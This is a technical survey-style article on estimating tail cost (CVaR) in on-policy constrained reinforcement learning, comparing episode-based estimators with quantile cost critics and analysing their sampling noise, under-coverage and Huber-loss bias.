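# Quantile and distributional cost critics as CVaR estimators in on-policy constrained reinforcement learning

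## Cumulative cost, CVaR and the shortage of tail episodes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, for things the designer wants to keep rare or small, such as collisions or battery drain. The agent must then earn as much reward as possible while keeping the accumulated cost under a limit.

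Most methods limit the average cost, which can hide a few very bad episodes. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car with two roads to the same goal. The first road has a lower average cost but a longer right tail, so its total cost is more likely to exceed 10. A limit on the average favours the first road, which is the wrong choice if a total cost above 10 is catastrophic. A common remedy is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes.

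Enforcing such a limit requires estimating the CVaR under the agent's current behaviour, but the worst few per cent of episodes are scarce by definition. Some methods average the worst episodes in the sample. Others train a neural network, called a quantile cost critic, to predict quantiles of future cost, then compute the CVaR from its predictions.

### The decision process and the on-policy loop

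The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and draws an action from the probabilities that its policy assigns to that state. It receives a reward and a cost and moves to a next state, whose distribution depends only on the present state and action. The cost return C is the discounted sum of costs from a given state to the end of the episode:

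C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later costs count. C is a random variable because the same policy can produce a different C each time it starts from the same state. The usual problem is to maximise the expected reward return subject to E[C] ≤ ℓ, where ℓ is the cost limit. The tail version replaces E[C] with the CVaR of C. When γ is below 1, the constrained quantity differs from the episode's total cost, so two papers with the same nominal limit may be constraining different quantities.

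On-policy algorithms learn only from data gathered by the current policy. In each round, the algorithm runs the policy for a batch of episodes and fits its critics, which are networks that predict future reward and cost from a state. It uses the critics to compute each action's advantage, which is how much more reward or cost the action led to than the policy's average from that state. It then changes the policy slightly and discards the batch, because the old episodes are not samples from the new policy's cost distribution.

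Each policy update must be small because the advantages describe the old policy and become misleading far from it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits the update through its objective. For each sampled action, PPO divides the new probability by the old one and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It clips the ratio to a narrow interval around 1, which removes the incentive to push it further. The policy and the value critic train together on the same batch, as shown in the pseudocode in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024). Plain PPO does not account for costs. Constrained variants add a cost penalty whose weight, a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the estimated cost exceeds the limit.

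Trust-region methods explicitly limit the size of each policy update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017) maximises an estimate of the new policy's reward while keeping the estimated cost within its limit and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old action probabilities below a fixed threshold. CPO has a bound on how far a single update can exceed the cost limit, but Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that this bound does not account for errors in estimating costs and advantages from sampled episodes. Errors in the cost estimate therefore directly affect the policy update under either scheme.

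### VaR and CVaR for costs

Fix a tail level ε, the fraction of worst outcomes that counts, for example 0.1 for the worst tenth. The value at risk (VaR) is the smallest number that the cost return exceeds with probability at most ε. In other words, it is the (1−ε)-quantile. CVaR has three equivalent forms when the cost return is continuous, and each corresponds to a different way of estimating it. As a tail mean, it is the expected cost return given that the VaR has been reached:

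CVaR = E[ C | C ≥ VaR ]

As an average of upper quantiles, with q(τ) for the τ-quantile of C, it is

CVaR = (1/ε) ∫ q(τ) dτ, with τ running from 1−ε to 1

And as a minimum, in a form that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, it is

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/ε) · E[(C − η)⁺] }

where (x)⁺ stands for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The η that attains the minimum is the VaR. Episode-based methods build on the first and third forms, and quantile critics on the second.

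The first form can misstate the CVaR when cost returns take discrete values, as collision counts do. Suppose C is 0 with probability 0.85, 10 with probability 0.10 and 50 with probability 0.05. At ε = 0.1 the VaR is 10, and the first form gives the mean of all outcomes at or above 10, which is about 23. But the worst tenth of outcomes is half 50s and half 10s, so the CVaR is 30, as the second and third forms both give.

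CVaR is never below the VaR at the same ε. A policy that keeps its CVaR under ℓ therefore exceeds ℓ with probability at most ε, but a policy that meets this probability bound can still have a CVaR above ℓ. So a CVaR limit is stricter than a VaR limit, and it also depends on how high the costs are in the worst episodes.

Papers write the CVaR level in incompatible ways, but all of them describe the same fraction of outcomes once converted to ε. Tangri and Calliess use ε as above. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses a confidence level α near 1, so the worst tenth is α = 0.9 and the factor in front of the expectation is 1/(1−α). That paper's text describes CVaR as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses, but its formula averages the worst 1−α. Jung and colleagues write the level as 1−ε₀. *Boosting CVaR Policy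 Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses rewards, where the bad tail is the lower one, and its α = 0.1 means the worst tenth.

### Estimating CVaR from whole episodes

The method of Chow and colleagues shows how a constraint can run on sampled episodes alone. Each iteration runs N episodes under the current policy and then makes three updates (here in ε notation):

- A running guess η at the VaR goes up if more than εN of the episodes cost at least η, and down if fewer do.
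- The policy moves to improve its main objective and also to make the episodes above η less likely, each in proportion to its excess C − η. Episodes below η contribute nothing to this second part.
- The Lagrange multiplier rises if η plus 1/ε times the average excess, taken over all N episodes, is above the limit, and falls if it is below.

The guess η moves fastest and the multiplier slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a locally optimal policy, but their proof relies on step sizes that shrink towards zero over an unlimited run, so that the noise of single batches averages out. A run of a few hundred updates averages out much less of this noise. They also warn that gradients may have high variance when each observation is a whole episode, especially when episodes are long.

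The CVaR value alone can be estimated more directly by sorting the N cost returns and averaging the largest εN. When εN is a whole number, this average equals the Rockafellar–Uryasev minimum with the expectation replaced by the sample average. Estimators built from the sorted sample in this way are asymptotically normal, as *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) sets out for financial losses, so a standard error is a sensible way to describe their noise in large samples.

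Now take a batch of 30 episodes at ε = 0.1. Three episodes make up the estimate.

How noisy is an average of three? Suppose the cost returns follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a convenient case because the excess over any threshold is again exponential with mean 1. The VaR is ln 10, about 2.30, and the CVaR is 3.30. The formula that Tangri and Calliess derive needs two further quantities, the mean excess over the VaR (here 1) and the mean squared excess (here 2). It gives a variance of

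(1/N) · (2/ε − 1²) = 19/N

which for N = 30 is a standard error of about 0.80, nearly a quarter of the quantity itself. The plain average cost from the same batch has a standard error of 0.18. To know the CVaR as precisely, in absolute terms, would take 19 times as many episodes, or 570 per policy update.

Suppose the CVaR limit is 4 and the policy's true CVaR is somewhat below it. If an estimate one standard error too high is 4.10, the algorithm tightens a constraint that the policy already satisfies. An estimate that is too low can lead the algorithm to accept a policy that exceeds the limit.

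The standard error of 0.80 includes the error from estimating the threshold from the same 30 episodes. Treating the threshold as known understates the noise, because it gives 0.58, the standard deviation of the excess costs in the tail (1) divided by √3. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010), a work on insurance and banking losses, makes this general point and adds that for heavy-tailed distributions the error in the tail mean is typically much larger than the error in the quantile. The exponential has a fairly mild tail, so 0.80 may be too low for environments with rare disasters.

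The figure of 0.80 is also a large-sample approximation, but the estimate averages only three episodes. For the exponential distribution, an exact calculation gives the average of the top three out of 30 a standard deviation of 0.76 and a mean of 3.16. So the approximation is good here, but the estimator is on average 0.14 too low. In general, minimising over η on the same sample that is used to evaluate the result makes the estimate too small on average, and for a safety constraint underestimating is the worse error. About 4 per cent of batches of 30 (0.9 to the power of 30) contain no episode above the true VaR.

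### The effective sample is εN

Tangri and Calliess generalize this example. They define an estimator's effective sample size as the number of episodes that make a non-zero contribution to it. For CVaR, only episodes above the VaR contribute, so the expected effective sample size is εN. They show that the relative variance of the CVaR estimate, which is its variance divided by the square of the true CVaR, grows in proportion to 1/(εN) as ε shrinks.

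For any policy, the relative variance of the constraint's estimated policy gradient is at least (1−ε)/(εN), where N is the number of episodes. With 30 episodes at ε = 0.1, that is 0.3, which means a typical error of at least 55 per cent of the gradient's length. At ε = 0.02, the level in their experiments, 30 episodes would give at least 1.6, and the error would usually be longer than the gradient. Doubling the number of episodes only halves this bound.

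The result for the constraint value, the gap between CVaR and the limit, is weaker because it assumes that this gap stays proportional to the distance between CVaR and VaR. If the cost return has a maximum, that distance can shrink to zero as ε falls. For a cost return uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it is ε/2. When the distance does shrink and the gap to the limit stays fixed, the constraint value becomes easier to estimate at small ε, but the gradient does not.

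Let f be the fraction of episodes with any cost. If costs are so sparse that f is at or below ε, the VaR is zero and the effective sample is fN, which may be smaller than εN. If costs are also never negative, the third formula above reduces to CVaR = E[C]/ε, so a CVaR limit is equivalent to a limit on the average cost with the threshold multiplied by ε. Results at ε = 0.1 from an environment where 5 per cent of episodes incur a cost therefore cannot show whether a method handles the tail better than an average-cost method would.

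The derivation assumes no critic. Tangri and Calliess also measured the relative variance on IcyLake, a small grid world, over 30 random seeds and with critic-based advantages for the policy gradient. The relative variance for CVaR still grew as ε fell. They used CVaR-CPO for this measurement, which has a distributional cost critic, so a critic may not remove the problem.

Work on maximising the CVaR of reward faces the same shortage of tail episodes. Luo and Delage note that the standard policy gradient uses only αN of N episodes, and that it can vanish when the worst episodes all have the same return, because each return then equals the quantile. Integer costs could make the gradient of a CVaR constraint vanish in the same way. Another complaint in that literature is that the agent never learns from its best episodes. This is less of a problem in constrained RL, where the reward part of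 the update still uses the whole batch.

### What a learned distribution promises

Several methods use more of the batch. For the reward problem, *Return Capping* (Mead et al., 2025) keeps every episode and truncates the returns above a threshold. Tangri and Calliess replace CVaR with a bound that needs only the mean and variance of the cost return. The bound holds for any distribution, but it is conservative. In their IcyLake tests, violation rates settled at between a quarter and a half of what the constraint allowed. Assuming a normal distribution would be less conservative, but it can be very inaccurate. At the policies their method reached on EcoAnt, a simulated walking robot with a battery budget, a normal distribution with the measured mean and variance understated the violation rate by a factor of about two million. Hou, Chen and Rui, in *BCPPO* (2026), instead penalise disagreement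 among several cost critics, partly because they regard distributional critics as added complexity.

Chow and colleagues had already proposed a critic that avoids this shortage by tracking cost within the episode. They add to the state the amount of cost left before the episode reaches η, and apply a penalty at the end for any excess over η. The expected penalty then behaves like an ordinary value function, so the critic can learn it from single transitions. But the critic needs this extra state variable, and the variable's initial value is an estimate of the VaR that keeps changing during training.

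A quantile cost critic aims to learn the shape of the cost-return distribution without fixing a threshold in advance or assuming a family of curves. CVaR is awkward to learn directly because, as Luo and Delage explain, the CVaR of an episode does not decompose into the CVaRs of its steps. But the distribution can be learned recursively, because the cost return from a state is the immediate cost plus γ times the cost return from the next state. The critic therefore learns quantiles of this distribution by quantile regression, and averaging the upper quantiles then gives an estimate of CVaR.

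If the 30 episodes last 1,000 steps each, the episode-based estimator has three observations to average, while the critic has 30,000 training targets, one for every transition. The critic also learns from low-cost episodes, which show what cost to expect from the states they pass through. If two episodes reach similar states and only one ends with a high cost, the network can generalise across those states and assign some of the risk to the other episode. The network keeps its weights after the batch is discarded, so it retains some information from earlier rounds, although that information describes earlier policies. It also gives an estimate at every state, whereas the episode-based estimator gives a single number for the whole batch.

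The 30,000 targets add no severe episodes, since they all come from the same 30 episodes, and targets within an episode are strongly correlated. If three of those episodes were severe, they are still the only direct evidence about the upper tail. Beyond that, the critic's tail estimates depend on generalizing between similar states and, in most training schemes, on its own earlier predictions.

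## How a quantile cost critic is trained on fresh rollouts

An ordinary critic predicts the average cost return because it minimises squared error, and the mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from the samples. A quantile critic needs a loss that is minimised at a chosen quantile. Koenker and Bassett introduced quantile regression, which provides such a loss, in 1978 (*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, 2019). *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a neural network to predict the distribution of future reward. Cost critics use the same method with costs in place of rewards.

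### The pinball loss

Let θ be the prediction for the quantile fraction τ, let y be one sampled cost return, and let u = y − θ be the error. The pinball loss is

ρ_τ(u) = τ · u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ) · |u| if u < 0

A prediction that is one unit too low therefore costs τ, and one that is one unit too high costs 1 − τ. At τ = 0.95, predicting too low is 19 times as expensive as predicting too high. (The text of Dabney and colleagues states the two weights the other way round, but their formula agrees with the one here.)

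Averaged over the cost return C, the loss is

L(θ) = τ · E[(C − θ)⁺] + (1 − τ) · E[(θ − C)⁺]

Write F(θ) for the probability that C is at most θ, and suppose that C is continuous. Raising θ slightly shrinks the first term whenever C lies above θ and enlarges the second whenever C lies below it, so

dL/dθ = −τ · (1 − F(θ)) + (1 − τ) · F(θ) = F(θ) − τ

This derivative is zero when F(θ) = τ, that is, when θ is the τ-quantile. Because F never decreases, the derivative changes from negative to positive there, so the point is a minimum.

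When costs are discrete, more than one prediction can minimize the loss. In the earlier example of a cost return of 0, 10 or 50, F equals 0.95 from 10 up to 50, so every prediction in that range minimizes the loss at τ = 0.95, and training does not favor 50 over 10.

### One update by hand

Suppose the atom at τ = 0.95 predicts 20 and the five targets are 4, 9, 13, 17 and 60. Each target below the prediction contributes −0.05 to the gradient descent update, and each target above it contributes +0.95. The four low targets contribute −0.20 in total and the high one +0.95, for a sum of +0.75. The average over the five targets is +0.15, so a step size of 1 raises the prediction to 20.15.

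The update would have been the same if the last target had been 21 instead of 60, because a target's effect depends only on whether it is above or below the prediction. The atom therefore needs many updates to reach a distant tail. It stops rising when 19 targets fall below it for every one above, since 19 downward steps of 0.05 cancel one upward step of 0.95.

If the critic's 0.95-quantile atom at the start state is already correct, a batch of 30 episodes has 1.5 cost returns above it on average. About 21 per cent of batches (0.95 to the power of 30) have none, and the update then moves the atom down by 0.05. A batch with three moves it up by 0.05. The shortage of tail episodes therefore still causes noise in the upper atoms.

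### QR-DQN: fixed fractions

The 2017 algorithm, QR-DQN, extends DQN, an off-policy method that learns the value of each possible action and then picks the best. Its network outputs M numbers per action. Atom i stands for the slice of the distribution between the fractions (i − 1)/M and i/M, and it carries probability 1/M. The training fraction for atom i is the middle of the slice:

τ̂ᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2M)

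With M = 10, the fractions are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Dabney and colleagues chose midpoints because one number has to represent all the quantiles in a slice, and their median has the smallest average absolute distance from them. Since quantiles come in rising order, the median is the quantile at the slice's midpoint. Together, the midpoint quantiles minimise the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the true and approximate cumulative distribution curves.

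QR-DQN used M = 200 atoms on Atari games. With ε = 0.1, a cost critic of that size would have 20 atoms in the worst tenth of outcomes, whereas one with M = 10 would have only one.

Training on a single transition, from state s to state s′ with cost c, goes as follows (leaving out the action for now):

1. The network predicts the atoms θ₁(s), …, θ_M(s).
2. It predicts the atoms at s′ as well. Multiplying each by γ and adding c turns them into M targets, which the update treats as fixed numbers.
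3. The algorithm compares every atom with every target, which gives M² temporal-difference errors: δᵢⱼ = c + γθⱼ(s′) − θᵢ(s).
4. It applies the pinball loss at τ̂ᵢ to each error, averages over the targets j and sums over the atoms i.

Every atom is compared with every target because the targets together are a sample of possible cost returns from s, and estimating each quantile requires the whole sample. Suppose that s leads to a safe state with probability 0.9 and to a dangerous one with probability 0.1, and that the cost return is always 0 from the safe state and always 10 from the dangerous one. With c = 0 and γ = 1, the 0.95-quantile at s is 10, whereas averaging the 0.95-quantiles of the two successor states, weighted by their probabilities, would give 1.

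Dabney and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a single set of atoms if the policy is fixed and each step is carried out exactly. Each round multiplies the largest disagreement between two sets of predictions by at most γ. The proof does not cover neural networks or a policy that changes between rounds.

The pinball loss has a kink at zero, so its pushes do not fade as the prediction approaches the target. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this would hamper neural networks, and they rounded off the kink with the Huber function:

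L_κ(u) = ½u² if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − ½κ) otherwise

The quantile Huber loss weights this function in the same way as the pinball loss:

ρ_τ^κ(u) = |τ − 1[u < 0]| · L_κ(u)

where 1[u < 0] is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. On 57 Atari games, the median score relative to human players was 211 per cent with κ = 1 and 199 per cent with the plain pinball loss. That is an off-policy result about game scores, from an agent that chose actions by the mean of the distribution. It is no evidence for accurate upper quantiles, which the squared zone in fact biases.

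### IQN: sampled fractions

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the implicit quantile network (IQN), which takes the fraction τ as an input instead of using a fixed grid, and returns the matching quantile, written q(s, τ) here. One set of layers turns the state into a vector of features. The network also computes 64 cosines from τ, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63, and a learned layer maps them to a vector of the same length as the feature vector. The network multiplies the two vectors element by element, and its last layers turn the product into a quantile value for each action.

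For each transition, the algorithm draws M fractions τᵢ and, separately, M′ fractions τ′ⱼ, all uniformly between 0 and 1. The errors are

δᵢⱼ = c + γq(s′, τ′ⱼ) − q(s, τᵢ)

Evaluating a quantile function at a uniformly random fraction gives a random draw from the distribution, so the M′ targets are a sample of the cost returns that the critic predicts. The loss is the quantile Huber loss at τᵢ, averaged over j and summed over i. The IQN version divides the Huber term by κ, which has no effect at κ = 1. At other thresholds, it makes the gradient for errors larger than κ equal to that of the pinball loss.

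Dabney and colleagues tried 1, 8, 32 and 64 fractions for each set on six Atari games. More fractions sped up early learning, but eight in each set gave most of the long-term gain. Their agent again chose actions by the mean, so the test gives little evidence about the tails. With eight uniform draws, there is a 43 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 8) that none lands in the top tenth, in which case the transition doesn't directly train any quantile there. A critic used to estimate CVaR at ε = 0.1 may need more draws than this default, or draws concentrated near 1.

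Both designs have successors. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists networks that force the quantiles into increasing order and a 2025 extension of IQN that learns both quantiles and expectiles (their squared-error counterparts). *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) applied IQN to constrained policy optimisation.

### What changes on-policy

In PPO, the critic can predict the cost return from the state alone because a separate policy network chooses the actions. DQN needs a value for every action because it chooses actions by comparing their values. The distribution predicted by a state-only critic includes randomness from both the policy's choice of action and the environment. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) points out that with continuous actions, the distribution at the next state is a mixture over infinitely many actions,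 which is infeasible to compute from a critic that takes both state and action as input. A state-only critic avoids this computation by learning the mixture directly.

This works because the actions in the batch come from the policy whose costs the critic is meant to estimate. A state-only critic trained on data from an older policy would learn that policy's costs instead. A critic that also takes the action as input can reuse old transitions, because its targets can be computed with the current policy's next action. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) does this with a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a replay buffer, and its off-policy algorithm computes targets with slowly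 changing copies of the critics.

On-policy training is simpler. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) presents a constrained variant of PPO that uses batches of complete episodes (30 in the experiments). The algorithm computes the discounted cost from every step to the end of its episode, then fits the cost critic to these costs for a fixed number of gradient steps. This critic predicts only the mean. Replacing its squared error with the pinball loss and its single output with M atoms would make it a quantile critic.

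The set number of gradient steps matters because the next batch comes from a different policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that the critic's regression target drifts as the policy changes, and that the critic's error can bias the policy update. For a quantile critic, the drift affects some atoms more than others. Under plain gradient descent, an atom moves on average in proportion to τ − F(θ), the negative of the derivative above. Suppose the policy becomes so much safer that every cost return falls below the old predictions. This quantity is then −0.5 for the median atom and −0.05 for the 0.95 atom, so the upper atom comes down a tenth as fast and the estimated CVaR stays too high for a while. Optimisers that rescale gradients, and network layers that the atoms share, will change that ratio.

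Suppose instead that the policy becomes riskier and 10 per cent of cost returns now exceed the old 0.95-quantile. The average push is then +0.05, so the estimate also moves slowly, and it stays too low until it catches up with the increase in risk. More passes over the batch would shorten the lag, but they would also fit the upper atoms more closely to the few severe episodes in the batch.

### One step, n steps or the whole episode

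The target can contain more observed costs than one. A one-step target adds a single observed cost to the critic's prediction at the next state:

cₜ + γθⱼ(sₜ₊₁)

An n-step target adds n observed costs before it turns to the prediction:

cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹cₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿθⱼ(sₜ₊ₙ)

Each of these gives M targets, one per predicted atom. The full-return target is the discounted sum of observed costs to the end of the episode. It contains no predicted atoms, so it is a single number and there are only M errors to compute.

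Kim and colleagues describe the usual trade-off, in which a one-step target has low variance and high bias, and increasing the number of steps, n, lowers the bias and raises the variance. With γ = 0.99, the critic's own prediction has a weight of 0.99 in a one-step target and about 0.37 in a 100-step target. One-step targets are also slow in on-policy training, because if the algorithm computes the targets once per batch, a collision's cost moves back only one step per batch, except where the network generalises between states. A full-return target assigns that cost to every earlier state at once.

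Multi-step targets are easier to use on-policy than off-policy. Old data come from policies that chose actions with different probabilities than the current one, so Kim and colleagues have to reweight each n-step target by a product of probability ratios. Fresh rollouts don't need this correction because the current policy collected them, which makes every ratio 1.

A quantile critic has to learn the spread of full returns, so this variance is not noise as it is for a critic that estimates only the mean. Each full return is an exact draw from the distribution the quantile critic estimates, but the tail is hard to learn because so few draws fall in it.

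PPO's standard target is unsuitable for the same reason. PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which blends targets of all lengths with weights set by a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The critic then regresses onto the return implied by that blend, as *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. By design, the blend has less spread than the real returns. Suppose an agent is 50 steps from a junction where the remaining cost is 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, with no other costs and γ = 1. The mean is 10 and the 0.95-quantile is 100. If the mean critic is correct and λ = 0.95, the blended target in a bad episode is 10 + 0.95⁵⁰ × 90, or about 17, so quantile regression would put the 0.95 atom near 17 rather than 100.

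A distributional version therefore has to mix distributions instead of averaging numbers. *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this in a distributional PPO for legged robots. Its critic is a QR-DQN network that takes only the state as input. A sample-replacement scheme, SR(λ), produces the targets, giving the one-step target distribution at λ = 0 and the N-step one at λ = 1. For λ between 0 and 1, the target set contains values from targets of different lengths, so a cost return of 100 stays at 100 but appears in fewer or more of the samples. The TD(λ) target distribution of Kim and colleagues follows the same principle.

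### Distributional critics in PPO since 2025

Recent on-policy work has mostly used these critics for reward. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) trains PPO to choose marine areas for protection and replaces its ordinary critic with a state-only IQN, using eight sampled fractions per update and the quantile Huber loss. The return levelled off after about 150 updates, whereas PPO with the ordinary critic was still improving at update 300 and had not reached the same level. Each update took about 770 seconds with the IQN critic and 227 with the ordinary one. Every figure comes from a single training run, and the paper compares returns and species counts, not how well the critic predicted them.

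The same experiment could not have tested the tail separately from the average, because each trained model ended with the same species counts under all ten random disturbance patterns. The CVaR variant also trains on the worst quarter of the episodes instead of using the critic's quantiles.

Shaik, Smereka and Wang (2025), in *Generalized Advantage Estimation for Distributional Policy Gradients*, learn a distribution of reward returns from the state and add it to three policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO. They measure the gap between two distributions by integrating the difference between their quantile functions. The integral of a quantile function from 0 to 1 is the mean, so their advantage equals the ordinary GAE advantage computed from the means of the learned distributions. They acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in shape. The policy therefore receives no information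 about the tail, and any benefit must come from learning a better mean.

Two methods for training language models use fixed fractions. The critic in *DVPO* (2025) has several output heads on a shared network, each predicting M quantiles, and averages the heads. Its fractions are j/M instead of midpoints, so the highest is 1. At τ = 1 the pinball loss does not penalize overestimates, so any prediction at or above the largest target minimizes it. A cost critic with the same grid could therefore keep overestimating its top atom. *DFPO* (2026) extends GAE to distributions by subtracting sorted quantiles position by position. Averaged over possible next states, these differences contain the mean of the successors' upper quantiles. In the example of the safe and dangerous states, that mean was 1 instead of 10.

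Direct measurements of accuracy come from simpler or off-policy settings. In the QR-DQN paper, Dabney and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in a small windy grid world, using 1,000 simulated episodes as the reference. A table of 32 atoms per state, trained with one-step targets, came close to the true distribution at the start state. Ordinary temporal-difference learning also converged to the correct mean, so the advantage of the quantile method was in learning the distribution's shape. Training took 10,000 episodes under that fixed policy. An on-policy learner with 30 episodes per batch would need about 333 batches to collect as many, and its policy would change after each batch.

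*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) compared cost critics' predictions with recorded trajectories on simulated navigation tasks. The bias of its quantile critics converged to zero during training, while the other off-policy methods were either too pessimistic or unstable. The paper attributes this to mixing quantiles from several critics. Its critics were trained on data from a replay buffer, so the result may not hold for a critic trained on each batch only a few times.

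## Bias and poor calibration of the upper quantiles

The upper quantiles can be wrong even when the critic trains on full returns rather than its own predictions. Collecting more episodes would reduce the error from sampling noise but would not remove the bias.

### Sampling noise grows towards the tail

Take n independent cost returns from one state, and let f be the probability density of the cost return at its true τ-quantile. For large n, the variance of the estimated quantile is about

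τ(1 − τ) / (n f²)

The share of the sample that falls below the true τ-quantile is τ on average, with variance τ(1 − τ)/n. If that share is off by a small amount v, the quantile estimate moves by about v/f, where f is the probability density of the cost at the quantile. The variance of the estimate is therefore about τ(1 − τ)/(nf²), which is a classical result. In the tail, f is small, so a slight error in the share shifts the estimate a long way.

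For exponential returns with mean 1, the density at the τ-quantile is 1 − τ, and the variance of the quantile estimate simplifies to τ/((1 − τ)n). This is 1/n at the median, 9/n at τ = 0.9, 19/n at 0.95 and 99/n at 0.99. With 30 episodes, the standard error at τ = 0.95 is 0.80, and the true quantile is 3.00.

For exponential returns, the average of the worst fraction ε of episodes has the same large-sample variance as the quantile in the middle of that tail, at 1 − ε/2. With ε = 0.1 and a mean return of 1, both variances are 19/N for N episodes. At any one state, the top atom of a ten-atom critic, at 0.95, is therefore as noisy as the average of the three worst episodes out of 30, and the critic can improve on that average only by sharing information between states.

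Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026) note in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that there is still little theory on the noise in learned return quantiles. For a tabular problem with n simulated samples per state-action pair, they prove that the largest error over all atoms and states grows no faster than √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of atoms. In the exponential example, the standard error of the top midpoint atom grows at the same rate, since its variance is (2m − 1)/n, which rises from 19/n with 10 atoms to 399/n with 200. The paper's estimator uses targets computed from its own estimates, and the proof does not extend to neural networks.

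### Under-coverage

A network fits one function to all states instead of estimating each state's quantile separately, and this adds an error with a consistent direction. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, analyse a simple case, a linear model with d input features that minimises the pinball loss on n independent examples. The inputs are Gaussian, the true quantile is linear in them, and the noise can have almost any smooth distribution. Coverage is the probability that a new outcome falls at or below the predicted quantile. For τ above ½, large d and n, and a small ratio d/n, they prove that

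coverage ≈ τ − (τ − ½) · d/n

With d features and n examples, the share of outcomes above the predicted τ-quantile is then about (1 − τ) + (τ − ½) · d/n. For a nominal 0.95-quantile, this share is 9.5 per cent with ten examples per feature and 5.9 per cent with fifty, instead of the nominal 5 per cent.

Most of the shortfall in coverage comes from errors in the coefficients, which make the prediction too low for some inputs and too high for others. These errors do not cancel, because the density falls as the outcome grows above the peak of the distribution, so lowering a prediction there loses more coverage than raising it by the same amount gains. Suppose returns are exponential with a true 0.95-quantile of 3.00 in every state, and the critic predicts 2 in half the states and 4 in the other half. Returns exceed the prediction 13.5 per cent of the time in the first half and 1.8 per cent in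 the second, or 7.7 per cent on average instead of the intended 5 per cent.

The average prediction in this example is correct, so under-coverage does not imply that predictions are too low on average. A CVaR estimate averaged over many states could be unbiased even though too many returns exceed the upper atoms. But if every episode begins in the same state, the critic's error there is not averaged with errors at other states.

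On real data, neural networks underestimated an upper quantile more than linear models did. Bai and colleagues trained both to estimate the 95 per cent quantile on six regression datasets. The linear model covered 94 to 95 per cent of test outcomes, compared with 86 to 94 per cent for a network with layers 64 units wide and 74 to 93 per cent for one 512 units wide. In the worst case, about 26 per cent of outcomes exceeded a quantile that 5 per cent should exceed. Training only the last layer of the wide network raised coverage to between 93 and 95 per cent.

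These figures do not carry over directly to a cost critic, because the networks made 1,500 passes over their data. An on-policy critic usually makes far fewer over each batch, which leaves less room for overfitting. Bai and colleagues also analyze the extreme case of a linear model with many more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent until it fits every example exactly. The fitted model then no longer depends on which quantile the loss targets, so coverage drops to about one half whatever τ is, provided the noise is symmetric.

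### The Huber threshold moves the target

The quantile Huber loss of Dabney and colleagues has a different minimizer from the pinball loss. When a target lies within κ of the atom, its contribution to the gradient is proportional to its distance, so at κ = 1 a target 0.1 away contributes a tenth as much as one on the same side at distance 1 or more.

Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, treats the minimiser as an intermediary between the τ-quantile and the τ-expectile, which is what the same unequal weights give with squared errors. It approaches the quantile as κ shrinks and the expectile as κ grows. In the notation used here, it is the θ that satisfies

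τ · E[ min((C − θ)⁺, κ) ] = (1 − τ) · E[ min((θ − C)⁺, κ) ]

Put θ at the true quantile. A fraction 1 − τ of returns lies above it and carries weight τ, while a fraction τ lies below and carries weight 1 − τ, so weight times probability is the same on both sides. The balance then depends on the average distance to the returns on each side, with anything beyond κ counted as κ. For exponential returns with mean 1 and κ = 1, this average is 0.63 above the 0.95-quantile and 0.96 below it, because most of the distribution lies far below. The downward push is stronger, and the atom settles at 2.62 instead of 3.00. (A heavy enough tail can reverse the balance and bias the atom upwards.)

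Solving the equation for other thresholds gives the following values at τ = 0.95, again for exponential returns:

| κ ÷ mean cost return | Learned atom ÷ mean cost return | Returns above the atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pinball loss) | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% |
| 1 | 2.62 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 2.43 | 8.8% |
| very large (expectile) | 2.49 | 8.3% |

The threshold κ affects the relative error only through its ratio to the cost scale. If the mean cost return is 25 and κ = 1, the atom is 0.6 per cent too low, which is negligible next to the sampling noise. If the code first divides all costs by 100, the same κ makes the atom 17 per cent too low.

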